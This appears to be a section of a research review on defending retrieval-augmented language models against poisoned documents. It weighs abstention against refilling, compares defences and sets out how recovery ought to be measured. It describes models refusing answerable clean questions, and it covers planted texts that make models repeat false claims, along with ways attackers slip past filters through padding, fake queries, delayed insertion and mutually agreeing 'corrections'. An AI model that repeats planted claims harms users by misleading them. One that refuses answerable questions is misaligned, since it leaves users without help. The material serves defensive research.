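Pathak and Sharma started with a defence that keeps thousands of sample questions and rejects any new document that would rank highly for too many of them. This stops documents written to match many questions, but an attacker may care about only one. The researchers wrote ten fluent texts for each target question. All ten passed the check and took all ten places in the search results, and the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets.

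They then tried to detect the ten texts as a batch. They trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and honest batches, using features of the embeddings and their positions relative to the sample questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 4.2% of attacks. They also proved that, for any test limited to this information,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between attack batches and honest ones. It is 0 if the two kinds of batch have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is close to 0, a test can catch more attacks only by rejecting honest uploads at nearly the same rate.

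The inequality is correct, but whether TV is close to 0 depends on the experiments. For the hardest comparison, Pathak and Sharma moved the embeddings of honest batches to parts of the space that the sample questions covered poorly, where the attacks were, to imitate honest uploads on a new niche subject. When they left the honest batches in place, the classifier separated them from attacks perfectly. So the limit matters most for a corpus that often receives honest documents on new, obscure subjects.

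The paper is also wrong to treat the classifier's failure as showing how well any such test could do. A classifier can only show that TV is at least a certain size, so a better one might still find a difference.

The proof doesn't cover checks on the text itself or on who submitted it. A fluency filter flagged none of the attack texts, but a model that compared their claims with other documents might catch some. Checking submitters' identities would make attacks harder, because Pathak and Sharma's attacker could otherwise add the texts gradually from different accounts.

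Even verifying publishers' identities doesn't prove that they are independent. A digital signature can show that three publishers released three articles, but not whether all three relied on the same false press release. An operator who knows the publishers can reasonably treat some as separate sources, such as a land registry and a newspaper, but may have no reliable way to judge whether unfamiliar websites are independent.

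Pathak and Sharma had much more success by waiting until users asked questions. Their detector looked for groups of recently added documents that the search returned for very few questions. Planted documents turned up almost only for the question they targeted, while legitimate new documents on a subject usually turned up for many. The detector caught all 300 attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

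A refilling system could run this check on each replacement, but an attacker could evade it by waiting until the planted texts no longer count as recent, or by sending fake questions to make them look popular. The check might also reject a legitimate new document that answers a rarely asked question, which may be the document needed when few others are left.

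## When is it better to abstain, and how should recovery be measured?

A system should abstain when its answer is too likely to be wrong, given how much harm a wrong answer would do. It may be worth guessing a shop's opening hours, but not the required width of an escape stair. Measures of recovery should likewise count wrong answers and refusals separately, because a defence that turns hijacked answers into other wrong answers has helped much less than one that turns them into correct answers or refusals.

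### Refill or abstain?

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c, where c is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. Applied to the outcomes that Li and colleagues measured on hijacked questions, this gives:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then refill by relevance | 0.402 | 0.584 | 0.014 | 0.402 − 0.584c |
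| Filter, no refill | 0.210 | 0.730 | 0.060 | 0.210 − 0.730c |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "wrong" column includes the attacker's answers and drift. Refill scores 0.192 + 0.146c higher than no refill, so it is better whenever c is zero or more. But always abstaining is better than refill once c exceeds 0.402/0.584, or about 0.69. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), refill scores −0.18.

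Refill beats no refill even if an operator considers the attacker's answer more harmful than an ordinary mistake, because it produces fewer of both. If the penalty for drift is 0.5, refill also beats abstaining until the penalty for the attacker's answer reaches about 1.8.

These figures cover only questions that the attack had already hijacked. A live system can't tell which questions those are, so its policy has to cover clean questions too.

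The break-even c of 0.69 also reflects the model's weakness as much as the attack. With no attack and no filter, the same model answered 32.8% of questions correctly. If it never abstained, its break-even c would be 0.328/0.672, or about 0.49. GuardRAG answered 86% of attacked HotpotQA questions correctly, so its break-even c would be about 6 even if all its remaining replies were wrong.

### How sure does the model need to be?

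If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 41% for c = 0.69, 50% for c = 1 and 80% for c = 4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this rule in a test's instructions: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

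The hard part is estimating p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and notes that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. Neither of the confidence signals that Li and colleagues tried was a good guide to that chance.

A model may also apply a threshold inconsistently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with different wordings of the same 75% rule. One wording deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, while another gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A model that followed the rule would abstain on the same questions under both.

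In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial RAG products with c = 4. They asked 1,000 factual questions three times each, with one document per question. For 18 questions, the document did not contain the answer, which resembles a thin result. They counted any answer to those 18 as wrong, even if true, because the product was supposed to answer from its documents.

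| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Answered when the evidence was missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy but scored below OpenAI once wrong answers carried a penalty. CustomGPT.ai, the most cautious, had the lowest score, although its difference from Gemini could be due to chance. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were abstentions when the retrieved text contained the answer. So abstaining too often can hurt a system's score even when a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains.

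The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and only the other two products were told to decline when they lacked evidence. The test also involved no attack.

### Cordon-MAS: no certified evidence, no answer

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, built a defence that abstains unless it can certify enough evidence. It divides the work between four agents, all running on the same language model:

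1. The extractor is the only agent that reads the documents. It turns them into short factual claims, such as "Coltsfoot, supports, sleep", and so strips out persuasive wording.
2. The auditor checks each claim against claims from other documents and rejects the risky ones.
3. The gate decides whether the certified claims are enough to answer the question, and blocks the answer if they are insufficient or contradictory.
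4. The synthesizer writes the answer using only the certified claims.

The auditor's risk score for a claim is

R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65 and certifies it if R is at most 0.45. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half the other claims agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes.

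This is bad for a question with only one good source, because a lone honest claim looks just like a lone planted one.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on 50 questions from each of five datasets. They planted one document containing a false claim for each question, and a language model judged whether each reply endorsed that claim. The mean attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% for the undefended system. Cordon-MAS answered 60% of clean questions and abstained on the rest. On the three datasets where the researchers checked correctness, 78% to 86% of its answers were correct.

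### Is this safer, or too costly?

Abstaining can be better than answering because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer usually comes with no warning. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but cut the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3, so a reader couldn't have spotted a false stair width from the tone. When a mistake could make a building unsafe, a 40% refusal rate may be acceptable.

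The case against is that many users get nothing, even with no attack. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives the share of all clean questions that Cordon-MAS got right:

| Dataset | Questions answered | Answers correct | All questions correct | Undefended system, all questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
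| NQ | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
| MS MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |

Yu and colleagues summarise the trade-off as about 49% correct answers with the defence and 53% without it. The 49% combines an answer rate from five datasets with an accuracy from three, and the 53% doesn't match the 60% average in their results table. More importantly, the small average difference hides a gain of 18 points on SciFact and a loss of 27 on NQ.

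Whether the NQ loss is worth it depends on c. Cordon-MAS gave plainly incorrect answers to about 3% of all clean NQ questions, compared with 14% for the undefended system. If partly correct answers score zero, Cordon-MAS scores higher than the undefended system only when c is above about 2.5. If they count as wrong, that threshold falls to about 1.2. On SciFact, Cordon-MAS scores higher at every c. Attacks would increase its advantage, but most operators will see many more clean questions than attacked ones.

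Three changes that Yu and colleagues made to their prompts during development raised the share of SciFact questions answered from 14% to 74%, with the same kind of evidence available. At least some of the remaining refusals could therefore be the result of prompt wording too. This suggests that the defence contributes to the loss of answers, although Yu and colleagues argue that it only reveals the loss.

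The low attack success rate may not be reliable either. When five planted texts presented the false claim as a correction, the attack succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions, even after the researchers had strengthened the auditor. The auditor mainly checks for independent support, and planted documents that agree with each other look like independent support.

A defence can also refuse the wrong questions. In the same experiments, TrustRAG declined 27% of clean questions but only 12% of attacked ones. In the building-rules experiment, the configurations that checked each sentence of the answer lost up to 74 points of clean accuracy. Deleting documents from outside an approved list stopped the attack with no measurable loss in the main configuration, so a low attack success rate didn't require refusing most questions.

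### Choosing how often to disturb clean questions

Abstaining or filtering on every question has significant drawbacks, so an operator may want to intervene only on the most suspicious ones. One version of CoordGuard's gate lets the operator set the intervention rate in advance.

Li and colleagues first recorded the suspicion scores of n = 500 clean questions. For a new question q with score A(q), the gate calculates

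p(q) = (1 + the number of clean questions that scored at least A(q)) / (n + 1),

and deletes the suspicious group only if p(q) ≤ α. With α = 0.10, it acts only if at most 49 of the 500 clean questions scored as high.

This method is conformal, so its guarantee comes from ranking the scores and doesn't depend on how they are distributed. If a new clean question is drawn the same way as the 500, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 501. Only a score in the top 50 triggers the filter, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 50/501, just under 10%. The measured false alarm rate was 9.6%.

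| Mode | Clean questions filtered | Attacked questions filtered | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 0.328 | 0.576 |
| Gate, α = 0.10 | 10% | 51% | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Always filter | 90% | 92% | 0.192 | 0.167 |

The gate achieved about 60% of the reduction in attack success with about 15% of the loss in clean accuracy. That looks worthwhile for most uses, though an attack that succeeds a third of the time is still a serious problem.

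The guarantee covers only how often the gate acts on clean questions, not how many attacks it catches or whether the model then answers correctly. The guarantee also fails if the questions or documents change, so Li and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the retriever, the embedding model, the corpus or k. Poisoned documents in the calibration data could raise the threshold and let later attacks through.

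Even a 10% false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions are under attack, the gate acts on about 51 of them and about 990 clean ones. Abstaining every time would refuse those 990 clean questions to deal with 51 attacked ones. Refilling makes more sense here because it could still answer most of the clean questions, but Li and colleagues tested refilling only in always-filter mode, so using it with the gate needs a separate test.

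A gate set to act very rarely is also easier to evade. Li and colleagues let an attacker choose passages that lowered the suspicion score. The gate remained effective when set to act on about 20% of clean questions. When it was set to act on about 5%, the share of attacked questions it filtered fell from 33% to 13%, and the attack success rate reached 0.505.

### Failures that a defence introduces

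A defence can stop the attacker's answer on some questions and cause it on others, but the change in the overall attack success rate (ASR) shows only the net effect. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong published a way to separate these effects. For each question, they record the model's answer with clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence, while keeping the question, the attacker's answer and the model the same.

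If the defence removes the attacker's answer on a share P of the attacked questions and introduces it on a share J, the net reduction is

N = P − J.

On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others. The total was 60 replies with and without the defence, which made it appear to have no effect.

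Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 replies that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it, and substring matching had counted the mention as a successful attack. The defence therefore introduced some failures but prevented more.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of defences. On NQ with one planted passage, substring matching gave 46 successful attacks for TrustRAG and 42 for a defence adapted from RobustRAG. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for the adapted defence.

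Simply telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence made things worse. By the judge's count, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on NQ.

A language-model judge couldn't classify TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect on 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, possibly in part because the replies were long, with a median of about 170 words. Dahal and Xiong therefore couldn't establish whether the defence preserved accuracy, and a judge that leaves so many answers unclassified can't measure recovery either.

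Simple software errors can affect the measured results as much as the scoring rule does. An early version of the researchers' code saved only the first line of the RobustRAG-based defence's final replies. As a result, with one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 23 of 100 HotpotQA replies instead of 60. With five planted passages, it appeared in 26 instead of 91.

### Thresholds that fail in use

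*Ranking Is Not Deciding*, also from October 2026, shows how a filter can do well on a benchmark for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Of the 21 published evaluations it surveyed, at least eight used poisoned texts that contained a copy of the question. Another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as repeated passages or an unusual length.

The researchers deleted only the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own NQ texts. The retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that a reimplementation of RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. RAGuard's near-perfect recovery in its developers' tests may therefore depend on how the attacker wrote the texts.

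AUROC, a common measure of filters, can hide this kind of failure. It is the probability that a filter gives a random poisoned document a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. It measures how well the filter ranks documents, but an operator also needs a threshold that separates poisoned documents from harmless ones.

The paper's own trained filter caught every poisoned medical text at first. After the researchers padded the texts to a normal length with shuffled, meaningless words, the filter missed 98.6% of them, although its AUROC was still 0.953. It would have missed 32% if its threshold had been reset to remove 5% of harmless documents.

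The filter had learned to give short texts higher suspicion scores, so padding the poisoned texts pushed their scores below the threshold, although most still scored higher than the harmless ones. When the researchers retrained the filter without document length, it missed only 2.6% of the padded texts. They tested 40 questions per corpus on their own filter, so the exact numbers may not apply to other filters. But the same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage from 0% to 83%.

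The original benchmark did not reveal the problem. None of the unpadded medical documents scored within the range of thresholds the researchers considered, so every threshold in that range looked equally good.

The threshold affects recovery because it determines how many documents pass the filter and how much poisoned content reaches the model. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the attack could report a recovery that a live system wouldn't achieve.

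### What a test of recovery should report

A useful test would report the following, separately for clean and attacked questions:

- How often filtering leaves an empty result, and how often it leaves a thin one. Identifying the thin ones takes a person or a tested automatic rater.
- The shares of replies that are correct, give the attacker's answer, give another wrong answer or abstain. These should add up to 100%, with any replies the judge can't classify shown separately. Readers can then calculate the score for their own value of c.
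- The filter's false positive rate and miss rate at a threshold fixed before the attack, along with whether the planted texts copy the question or differ in length from normal documents.
- Accuracy compared with a clean-corpus ceiling, as described below.
- Results with and without refill on the same questions.
- Results against an attacker who knows the refill rule.

One of Dahal and Xiong's examples shows why drift needs its own category. The question was which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship. The correct answer was Sohrai, the attacker's was Pongal, and the model answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". The attack failed, but the user still got a wrong answer.

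The ceiling is the accuracy of the same model on the same questions with a clean corpus and no filter. The share of the lost accuracy that refill recovers is then

(accuracy with refill − accuracy after filtering) / (ceiling − accuracy after filtering).

For CoordGuard on all attacked questions, this is (0.364 − 0.208) / (0.328 − 0.208), or 130%. The refill probably improved retrieval too, so a fairer ceiling would use the same mix of retrievers and number of documents.

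Testing the same questions with and without refill shows which answers it corrects and which it makes wrong. A 19-point gain could mean it corrected 19 answers in every 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 11 wrong. The test should also include a random refill of the same size, as Li and colleagues' test did.

The attacker should know how many documents the system retrieves, how it filters replacements and where else it searches. The corpus itself should contain enough planted texts to fill the original top-k and the places just below it. If the system searches the web, the attacker should be able to publish pages there. The number of planted texts should also vary. With k = 5, raising the number from three to five increased CoordGuard's ASR from 0.179 to 0.383, even without refill.

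The tester should then count how many planted texts enter as replacements and how many reach the model. One version of the attack should aim for refusals instead of a false answer, because an attacker can easily cause refusals in a system that abstains whenever its evidence looks doubtful.
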